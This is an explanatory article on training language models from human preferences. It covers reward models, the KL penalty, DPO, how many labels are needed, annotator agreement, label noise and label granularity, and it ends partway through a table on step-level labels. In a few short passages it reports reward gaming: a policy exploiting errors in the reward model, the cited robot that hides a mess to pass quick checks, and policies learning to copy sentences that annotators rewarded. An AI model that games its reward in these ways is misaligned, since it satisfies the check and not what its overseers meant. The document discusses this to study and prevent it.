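# Training language models on human preferences: how many judgements are needed, how fine, and how often

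## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its behaviour. For language models, annotators, most of them paid contractors, usually read two or more responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the method to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, using video games and simulated robots. OpenAI applied it to language models in 2019, and the release of ChatGPT made it widely known.

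A language model can write millions of responses during training, but human annotators are too slow and expensive to read them all. Whoever runs the training therefore has to decide what to ask annotators, how much text each judgement should cover, how often to collect new judgements, and how many to pay for.

### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, engineers train it on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, to predict each token from the ones before it. This makes the model good at continuing text, which is different from answering a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, names George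 W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further in the way described here, gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attributed the gap to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a webpage is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

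Reinforcement learning offers a way to train on the second task. It trains a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is already a policy. The situation is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. A reward is a number that rates an action. Training samples actions from the policy, rates them with the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters so that actions with high reward become more probable. An episode is one prompt with one response, and the next episode starts from an unrelated prompt.

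For some tasks the designer can simply write the reward down. Lambert's example is a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Nobody has a formula like that for a faithful summary or a tactful reply, though most people can tell a better one from a worse one when they see both. RLHF uses that ability in a loop:

1. The current model writes several responses to a prompt.
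2. An annotator records which response is better. This record is a label.
3. Engineers fit the reward model to the labels collected so far.
4. The policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy. No person reads these responses.

The loop can then start again with responses from the improved policy. In practice, the first round starts from a model that has already had some training beyond pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and first had them write example answers. They then trained the pretrained model GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts before collecting comparisons. Annotators preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting models, called InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

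Training on human preferences is no longer the only training that follows pretraining. Lambert describes a pipeline in which a growing share of the training is reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run the code. Human preferences still provide the signal for what no program can check, such as tone, style and many questions of judgement.

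### Fitting scores to choices

Reinforcement learning needs a number, and the annotator has supplied only a choice. The link between the two is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way to estimate scores from paired comparisons. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the scores:

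$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores two responses 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that annotators will choose the first response 73% of the time. A difference of 0 would predict an even split, and a difference of 3 would predict 95%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would again give 73%, because adding the same amount to both leaves the difference unchanged. A score therefore has meaning only relative to other scores, just as a chess rating helps predict who will win only when compared with the opponent's rating.

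To fit the scores, engineers start from a language model and replace its last layer, the one that produces token probabilities, with a layer that produces a single number. They then adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ for the other, this means minimising the average over all labels of

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

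In the example, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31, if the annotator picks the first response, and $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31, if the annotator picks the second. The size of the correction to the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the response the annotator rejected, so it is 0.27 for the expected choice and 0.73 for the surprising one.

A single label doesn't show how much better the preferred response is. The strength of a preference affects the loss only through disagreement between labels. If 100 annotators judge the same pair and 73 choose the first response, the loss is smallest when the scores differ by almost exactly 1. That difference is the same whether every annotator is slightly unsure or 73 feel strongly one way and 27 feel strongly the other.

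Practitioners adapt the basic form. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which moved the loop to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to pick the best of four responses, so the denominator has four exponentials instead of two. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the earlier work on games and robots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues assumed that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time, since people make some slips however obvious the answer is. That assumption would lower the 73% in the example to about 71%, and it caps predictions at 95%.

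### Training the policy against the scores

Once the reward model exists, the policy can be trained without people judging each response. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm uses the score to make that response more or less probable. Early work commonly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

Raising the score without restraint does not work. The reward model has learned from a limited range of text, and its scores for very different text are guesses that the policy can come to exploit, a failure known as over-optimisation. The standard precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\rho$ for the starting model, the algorithm maximises

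$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

If training has made the response with the score 1.2 twenty times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3.0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.3 and the policy receives 0.9. The penalty is called the KL penalty because the average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Ziegler and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02.

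Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy near the text on which the reward model is valid and to preserve some variety in the responses. In their experiments on style, the penalty was also part of the task. They asked annotators to reward story continuations that were happy or vividly descriptive, and relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

For any given scores, the policy that maximises the penalised reward has a known form:

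$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the two responses in the example were equally probable at the start. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy favours the first by $e^1$, or 2.7 to 1, which matches the annotators' split of 73 to 27. With $\beta = 0.1$ it favours the first by $e^{10}$, about 22,000 to 1. At the settings people actually use, then, training aims to turn a moderate majority preference into near certainty rather than reproduce the annotators' split, and it would do the same with a moderate error in the scores. Real training runs stop short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate it in a test with a known reward, and found a significant gap after 2 million episodes, which longer training largely closed.

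The same formula makes it possible to do without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the score, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and is far too expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

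$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Minimising the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, with the largest corrections on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. Training uses only pairs that have already been labelled, so the policy generates no new responses. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO, and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue. DPO saves a good deal of computation and needs no separate reward model, but it still needs annotators. It also can't use the large supply of unlabelled episodes that a reward model could score.

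### A few labels for many episodes

That supply of unlabelled episodes was the original reason for learning a reward. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) posed the problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Its designers want to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. That inspection takes too long to repeat for every training example, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which the robot can pass by sweeping the mess under the rug.

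Amodei and colleagues defined this as a learning problem in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. The agent could learn only from the episodes where it sees the reward, but that would generally be very slow. The aim is to learn almost as fast as if it saw the reward on every episode. The first approach they listed was to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions wherever the real reward is missing. They suggested starting with simple control tasks in which the agent sees the reward on a random 10% of episodes.

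They called the problem scalable oversight, but the term's meaning has since drifted. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) uses it for two problems, the cost of having people evaluate a system frequently and the difficulty of judging complex work such as a summary of a whole book. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) uses it for supervising models whose abilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. The cost of frequent evaluation is the problem that matters here, and it would remain even if annotators judged everything correctly.

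Christiano and colleagues put a learned reward to the test a year later. They reckoned that people would have to give several orders of magnitude less feedback than direct human scoring required, because the systems they wanted to train needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In their set-up three processes ran side by side: the agent played and learned from predicted rewards, people compared pairs of short clips of its play, and the reward model trained on the comparisons. On seven Atari games the agent never saw the score. It played for 50 million timesteps, and contractors made 5,500 comparisons, each between two clips of 25 timesteps. The share of play that people saw was therefore

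$$\frac{5{,}500 \times 2 \times 25}{50{,}000{,}000} = \frac{275{,}000}{50{,}000{,}000} = 0.55\%$$

At 15 timesteps a second, that is about 5 hours out of 926.

The agents learned a lot from human labels, but more in some games than in others. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than a standard algorithm trained on the real score, because the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert it never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each game was run only once with human labels, so the differences between games deserve some caution. Simulated robots needed fewer labels. Training with 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward, and 900 labels, given in under an hour, taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function.

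Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one Atari run cost about 25 dollars, and that 5,000 labels would cost about 36 dollars if the contractors earned the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. This balance of costs probably does not carry over to language models, because the Atari contractors averaged 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and reading an article and several summaries of it takes much longer.

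For language models, the ratio of episodes to labels is lower but still large. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy for 2 million episodes. For the style tasks, 5,000 labels were enough, or one for every 400 episodes. People preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for happy continuations and 86% for descriptive ones. The summary tasks used up to 60,000 labels, or as many as one for every 33 episodes.

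The ratio can be this low because each label changes the reward model's parameters, which changes the scores of all similar responses that the policy writes later. Mistakes in labels spread in the same way. The policies trained on 60,000 labels mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators had checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and training had then rewarded copying over 2 million episodes.

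### Number, frequency and granularity

The question of how often people need to intervene combines three quantities that can vary independently. The number of labels is how many judgements annotators make. The frequency of collection is how often they receive new responses to judge during training. Granularity is how much of the model's output one label covers, which could be a conversation, a response, a step or a phrase.

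| Experiment | Number of labels | When people gave them | What one label covered | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 comparisons | Throughout training, at a falling rate | Two clips of 25 timesteps | 50 million timesteps |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Up to 60,000 choices | Throughout training, with 19 refits of the reward model | Four whole summaries | 2 million episodes |
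| Ouyang and colleagues, instructions | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Mostly before reinforcement learning | Four to nine whole responses | 256,000 episodes |

Some experiments held the number of labels fixed and changed one other quantity. Ziegler and colleagues changed only the frequency, training one summarising policy on 60,000 labels gathered throughout training and another on 60,000 gathered entirely beforehand. Christiano and colleagues changed the granularity by replacing clips of robots with single frames. Granularity can also change without affecting the label count, since a comparison of two long essays and a comparison of two sentences each count as one label, though the first may take an annotator many times as long.

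The ratios also depend on what is counted. The 0.55% for Atari is a share of the play itself. The 3% for summaries divides labels by episodes, and each label was a choice among four summaries. Counting the summaries that annotators read would give up to 240,000, or 12% of the number of episodes. InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts come to about 13% of its 256,000 episodes. But a ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the same rankings contain between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairwise comparisons before ties are dropped, and the upper figure exceeds the number of episodes. Counting pairs overstates the information in the data, because the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as separate labels, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they went back to treating all the pairs from one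 prompt as a single unit.

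## What to ask annotators, and how reliable their answers are

The simplest label records which of two responses an annotator prefers. Annotators can also pick the best of several responses, put them in order, score each one separately, or say how strong their preference is. People answer some of these questions more consistently than others.

### Picking and ranking

Choosing between two responses is easy for annotators, and their choices are useful even when neither response is good. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook on RLHF, that the preferred response is often only better than the alternative shown, and that models can still learn from pairs in which both responses are wrong. But the format yields little information for the amount annotators have to read. In the summary tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, an annotator read up to 500 tokens of an article or post,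 plus up to 75 tokens per summary, so comparing two summaries takes up to 650 tokens of reading for one yes-or-no answer.

Ziegler and colleagues offered annotators four responses at a time to get more from each reading of the prompt. Four summaries bring the total reading to 800 tokens, about a quarter more than two would. This can double the information from each choice, since a two-way choice carries at most one bit and a four-way choice at most two. A four-way choice also gives three pairwise comparisons, between the winner and each of the other responses, but it leaves the order of those three unknown.

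Rankings fill in that order. Each of $K$ responses can be paired with $K-1$ others, and counting this way includes every pair twice, so a ranking of $K$ responses yields

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, hence InstructGPT's 6 to 36 per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues chose the format to collect comparisons faster.

The 36 pairs from one ranking are much less informative than 36 independent labels. Nine responses can be ordered in $9! = 362{,}880$ ways, so a ranking carries at most $\log_2 362{,}880 \approx 18.5$ bits, compared with 36 bits for 36 separate choices. The eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking already imply the other 28. Errors in the pairs are also correlated. If an annotator overlooks an invented fact and puts the worst of nine responses first, eight pairs are wrong, whereas eight separate annotators would all have to overlook it to produce the same errors.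 All 36 pairs also concern a single prompt, so the reward model learns little from them about other prompts.

Separate labels can also contradict each other, which is useful. If different annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the three responses are probably close in quality. One person's ranking never contains such a loop, so it doesn't show which pairs were close.

This overlap explains the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues saw with shuffled pairs. Each response appears in $K-1$ pairs, so a single pass through the data could update the reward model on the same text up to eight times. Averaging the loss over each prompt's pairs avoids this and, as Lambert explains, also stops prompts with many responses from dominating. Without averaging, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

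### Scores and strengths

Scoring each response separately shows whether both were excellent or both were terrible, which a comparison cannot show. In an early version of their experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which can carry more information per label than comparisons. But good annotators often used the scale differently, so their scores had to be adjusted before they could be compared. Scores bunched around values such as 7 and 8, which let careless annotators pass the quality checks with simple strategies. Scores also drifted as the policy improved and annotators got used to better text. In tests with artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores, so the researchers dropped the ratings.

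*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) measured some of these differences between annotators in aesthetic judgements. Annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81%. They agreed modestly more when they made pairwise choices instead. Each person's ranking then correlated with the group's at between 0.78 and 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

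Ratings can still make good training data. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators both rate two responses from 0 to 4 and compare them, then trained reward models on each kind of label. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better response in 2,985 pairs, a model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% and a plain Bradley-Terry model trained on the preferences scored 91.5%. The comparisons also contained information that the ratings lacked, since annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Training the ratings model further on the preferences raised its score to 93.7%.

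The 93.7% also depended on a third kind of answer, the strength of the preference. Annotators said whether the better response was slightly better, better or much better, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues coded as $m = 1$, 2 or 3. They compared two ways to use the number:

$$\text{margin loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

$$\text{scaled loss} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

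The margin loss pushes for a larger gap between the scores when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss counts a strong preference three times as heavily as a slight one. Among models trained from scratch, the one using the margin loss scored 91.5%, no better than one that ignored preference strength, and the one using the scaled loss scored 92.7%. These gaps are small. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also chose not to use the benchmark for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a larger dataset from the same company, because the best models exceeded 95% and some of the benchmark's pairs contained giveaways, such as a particular way of formatting the correct answer. It seems safest to conclude that ratings and graded preferences are both usable, and that collecting both on the same responses is worth considering.

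Annotators' answers do seem to be more reliable when they state a stronger preference. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better (46 comparisons), and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better (29 comparisons). These groups are so small that the gap could be chance. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) reports a much larger check, which held out one annotator's judgement at a time from the HelpSteer3 data. On pairs where the other annotators were unanimous, the held-out annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time when their preferences were weak, and 100% of the time when they were moderate or strong. Because the check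 covers only those pairs, neither number measures how often people agree in general.

Slight preferences may be less reliable, but they can still help train a reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), annotators answered on a nine-point scale of confidence. The low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than the others did, but leaving them out made it worse. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) discarded the weakest grade of preference and treated all the remaining labels as plain choices of equal weight.

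Designers also have to decide whether to allow ties. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left out the option so that annotators would look for small differences instead of avoiding a choice. When ties are allowed, they can account for most of the disagreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared research ideas, two human judges gave the same answer 44% of the time and opposite answers 10% of the time. In the remaining 46% of cases, one judge called a tie and the other did not.

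### How often people agree

Agreement rates are hard to compare because they depend on who the judges were, how many options they had and which responses they saw. Two people choosing at random agree 50% of the time with two options but 25% with four. The last column of the table below corrects for this by giving the share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, $(a - c)/(1 - c)$, where $a$ is the observed agreement and $c$ is the agreement expected by chance.

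| Study | Who was compared | Options | Agreement | Distance above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, happy continuations | Two authors | 4 | 62% | 49% |
| | Author and annotator | 4 | 44% | 25% |
| | Two annotators | 4 | 38% | 17% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Two authors | 4 | 61% | 48% |
| | Author and annotator | 4 | 38% | 17% |
| | Two annotators | 4 | 46% | 28% |
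| Stiennon and colleagues, pairs from one model | Researcher and annotator | 2 | 77% | 54% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, all training pairs | Researcher and annotator | 2 | 73% | 46% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two annotators | 2 | 73% | 45% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and annotator | 2 | 63% | 26% |

Ziegler and colleagues report their agreement rates inconsistently. The main text gives the agreement between authors and hired annotators as 38% for continuations and 46% for summaries. A more detailed table in the appendix, which the table above follows, gives those figures for pairs of annotators, and 44% and 38% for authors and annotators. Either way, the authors agreed with each other much more than with the hired annotators. Corrected for chance, the authors' agreement with each other of about 60% on four-way choices is equivalent to about 74% on pairs, which is close to what researchers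 and trained annotators achieved in later work.

Agreement depends on the difficulty of the comparison as well as the annotator's skill. Stiennon and colleagues reported the 77% for summaries from a single supervised model, because that part of the data had the most labels from researchers. Across their data, agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest pairs, which were two samples from the same trained policy, to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest pairs. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on the 77% subset, and about 95% of the time after discussing the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues left out any comparison on which either person was indifferent, which raises the agreement rate.

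The 63% from Bai and colleagues reflects their choice to let annotators decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful, and to select annotators by how well they wrote in conversation with the model instead of how often they agreed with researchers. The estimate rests on about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspected were harder than average. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to judge pairs from the same dataset, and their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), agreement between human annotators was higher, approaching 80% on 300 pairs of responses from two different models.

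Some of the highest agreement figures describe data after cleaning. The HelpSteer datasets use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, in a version that penalises large disagreements most. For the preferences collected by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, kappa was initially 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after they kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely, then to 0.878 after they removed pairs whose average preference was zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues also removed outlying judgements and disputed pairs before calculating the 0.890 they reported for the later dataset. Keeping the judgements that agree is bound to raise kappa, so 0.489 is a better measure of how often people agree. The first helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2* (2024) had a similarly low kappa of 0.465, which rose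 to 0.706 after reviews by at least two more people.

### What noise costs

An agreement rate can be turned into an estimate of how often each judge is right, under strong assumptions. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, and that two judges each find it with probability $p$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

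If two judges agree on 77% of pairs, the probability that a single judge is right is $p = (1 + \sqrt{0.54})/2$, or about 87%. At 63% agreement, it is $(1 + \sqrt{0.26})/2$, or about 75%. One remedy is to ask several people about each pair and take the majority answer. With three judges, the majority is right with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, and the same calculation extends to larger panels.

| Judges per pair | Majority is right, if two judges agree 77% of the time | Majority is right, if two judges agree 63% of the time |
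|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 75% |
| 3 | 95% | 85% |
| 5 | 98% | 90% |
| 7 | 99% | 93% |
| 9 | over 99% | 95% |

Labelling 10,000 pairs with 95% accuracy would therefore take 30,000 judgements in the first case and 90,000 in the second, where agreement is 14 points lower.

Data from Stiennon and colleagues can be used to check this model. Their annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies that each was right 83% of the time. If researchers were equally accurate, the majority of three annotators should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. The observed agreement with a researcher rose from 72% for one annotator to 77% for the majority of three, so the simple model predicts it surprisingly well.

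They nevertheless collected only one label for most pairs, so as to cover more of them. This is reasonable because fitting the reward model to all the pairs at once partly cancels errors in opposite directions on similar pairs. Bai and colleagues saw a sign of this when their largest reward model, trained on annotators' choices, agreed with researchers slightly more often than the annotators did.

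Averaging has limits that the usual measure of a reward model, its accuracy on test pairs, can miss. Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in the dataset from Bai and colleagues, then trained reward models on it. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive. It halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were reversed for one with 2 billion. These reversals were in addition to any mistakes already in the dataset.

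Wu then used the smaller reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. Reversing half the labels left them with no information, and the model trained on them picked responses that were no better than random ones, according to a model trained on the original labels. The corrupted model still gave its picks higher scores when it had more responses to choose from, so its scores alone would have wrongly suggested steady improvement. Those scores depended on surface features and tended to follow response length.

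The same experiments suggest that errors on close pairs do the most damage. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Real annotators would probably do less damage than this, since they might guess on close pairs but are unlikely to get them all wrong.

### When there is no right answer

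The arithmetic above treats every disagreement as a mistake by somebody. Suppose instead that half of the pairs are obvious, so everyone agrees on them, and the other half are exact ties, so people choose at random. Two judges will then agree 75% of the time, and the formula would give an accuracy of 85% for each judge and 94% for a panel of three. But the judges make no mistakes on the obvious pairs, and the ties have no right answer for a larger panel to find. The rise that Stiennon and colleagues saw with three votes implies that their annotators' disagreements were not all over ties.

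Differences of taste are harder to separate from error. If 83% of people prefer a short summary and 17% a detailed one, the agreement rate is the same as if everyone preferred the short one but chose wrongly 17% of the time. A majority vote gives a stable answer in both cases, but in the first case that answer goes against what 17% of people prefer.

Asking the same person to repeat a comparison partly helps to separate inconsistency from differences in taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten people who repeated their comparisons chose the same response only 68% of the time overall, even though they were judging answers to their own past questions and knew what they had wanted. If their errors were independent, two people with identical tastes would also agree only 68% of the time, which is within the range of agreement rates reported between different people. The sample is small,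 but it suggests that individual inconsistency could account for a good deal of the disagreement between people.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels do not record a preference at all. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, apparently because they had no settled opinion. They distinguish such answers from preferences formed on the spot, which depend on whatever seems important at the moment, and from answers that differ because annotators interpret the question differently. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive.

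These cases need different remedies. Repeating a question can reveal that an annotator has no opinion, and collecting more votes won't fix that. But an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency test, so the question itself needs to be clearer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and worry most about value-laden questions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent annotators therefore leaned one way, and their answers would not have cancelled out in a larger sample.

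In Wu's experiment, participants chose between two responses, and a second page then asked them to explain their choice. On some trials, that page showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice in 91% of 200 such trials, and many praised the text they had turned down. Because the page showed only one response, they could catch the switch only by remembering unfamiliar text. The result is also weak evidence about whether the original choice was sound, but it is a reason not to treat written justifications as proof that an annotator chose carefully.

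### How annotators came to reward copying

Annotators can also agree with each other for the wrong reason. Ziegler and colleagues told their annotators that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and that a bad one includes information not in the text. These short instructions did not discourage copying. The starting model sometimes copied sentences from the text, and because those sentences were accurate, annotators chose them and training made copying more common. After training on 60,000 labels, the policies copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.

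Copying did make the policy's summaries more accurate. When the authors checked 30 summaries from each task, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only statements that the source supported, compared with 6 of 30 for the starting model on each task. But accuracy does not explain how much annotators liked copied text. They preferred the first three sentences of the source to a summary written by a person 97% of the time for Reddit and 89% of the time for news. The authors concluded that annotators were not judging quality as the authors had meant it. They suspected that annotators were taking the shortcut of checking for copied sentences, which also lets an annotator finish more comparisons. Collecting judgements continuously during training made such habits harder to catch in time.

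Majority votes would not have helped, because they remove only the errors that annotators make independently. The agreement figures weakly support this account. On Reddit summaries, annotators agreed with each other more often than with the authors (46% against 38%), while on happy continuations they agreed more often with the authors. A shared shortcut would produce that pattern, but the margins of error are wide enough that chance could too.

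Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier project, tried to close the gap between researchers and annotators. Before writing the instructions, they labelled many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few annotators. In the new instructions, they listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and told annotators that weighing them would take practice. In paid training, new annotators learned which summary the researchers had chosen in some comparisons, and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers stayed on.

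The task changed too. Before seeing the post, annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they would have missed if they had read the post first. They were paid by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by hurrying. Between 10% and 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare annotators and show them where they had disagreed. The researchers and annotators discussed hard cases in a chat room, during office hours and on occasional video calls. To detect gradual changes in standards, the researchers included comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches, and tracked whether annotators' preference between the two changed.

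Agreement with researchers reached the levels in the table, and the new policies no longer depended on copying. These improvements can't be attributed to better-trained annotators alone, because Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models, collected labels in batches, trained only on Reddit posts (partly because copying works so well on news), and started from a model that had learned to imitate human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had already tried starting from such a model with their original annotators, and it cut whole-sentence copying from 71% to 6% on Reddit and from 98% to 30% on news.

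Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking annotators to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, rather than to choose the best of four. One summary may be accurate but incomplete and another complete but clumsy, so choosing between them requires annotators to decide which fault matters more. Two annotators may disagree about that and still agree that both faults are real.

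## How much of the output each judgement should cover

Christiano and colleagues, who asked people to compare clips of games and robots, found that longer clips improved the reward model more per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. With longer ones, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which that proportion held, which lasted 1 to 2 seconds. Shorter clips would have saved little time, and clips twice as long would have taken about twice as long to judge without being twice as useful.

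Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano and colleagues asked them to compare short clips, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time. Getting the same results with single frames would have taken many more comparisons.

A viewer can judge two seconds of video of a walking robot without seeing the rest, but an annotator judging text usually has to read the whole answer to tell whether its fourth sentence is relevant or true. Finer labels on text therefore seldom save reading, so the decision is mostly about how much the annotator should record while reading.

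### Credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of determining which parts of a long response were responsible for its good or bad label. In standard RLHF, the reward model scores the finished response and the policy receives that score at the last token. Lambert describes two ways of assigning that score to tokens. One treats the response as a single action, so every token shares the same score. The other trains a second model to predict the final score from the text so far, and credits each token according to how the prediction changes. In both cases, the reward model's score still covers the entire response.

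Suppose a ten-step solution to a mathematics problem has a mistake in step 7 and reaches the wrong answer. An annotator who labels the whole solution records "incorrect". That label is consistent with any of $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ combinations of right and wrong steps, and training on it directly makes all ten steps less probable, including the six correct ones before the mistake. The harm averages out only over many solutions, because correct steps also appear in successful ones. An annotator who labels each step up to the first mistake records six correct steps and one wrong one.

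Step labels have a greater advantage on harder problems. Suppose each step is equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong. The table shows the average information in each kind of label, in bits, for ten-step solutions.

| Chance that a step is wrong | Solutions that are right | Label on the whole answer | Position of the first wrong step | Average steps read before stopping |
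|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.93 bits | 3.05 bits | 6.5 |
| 30% | 3% | 0.19 bits | 2.85 bits | 3.2 |

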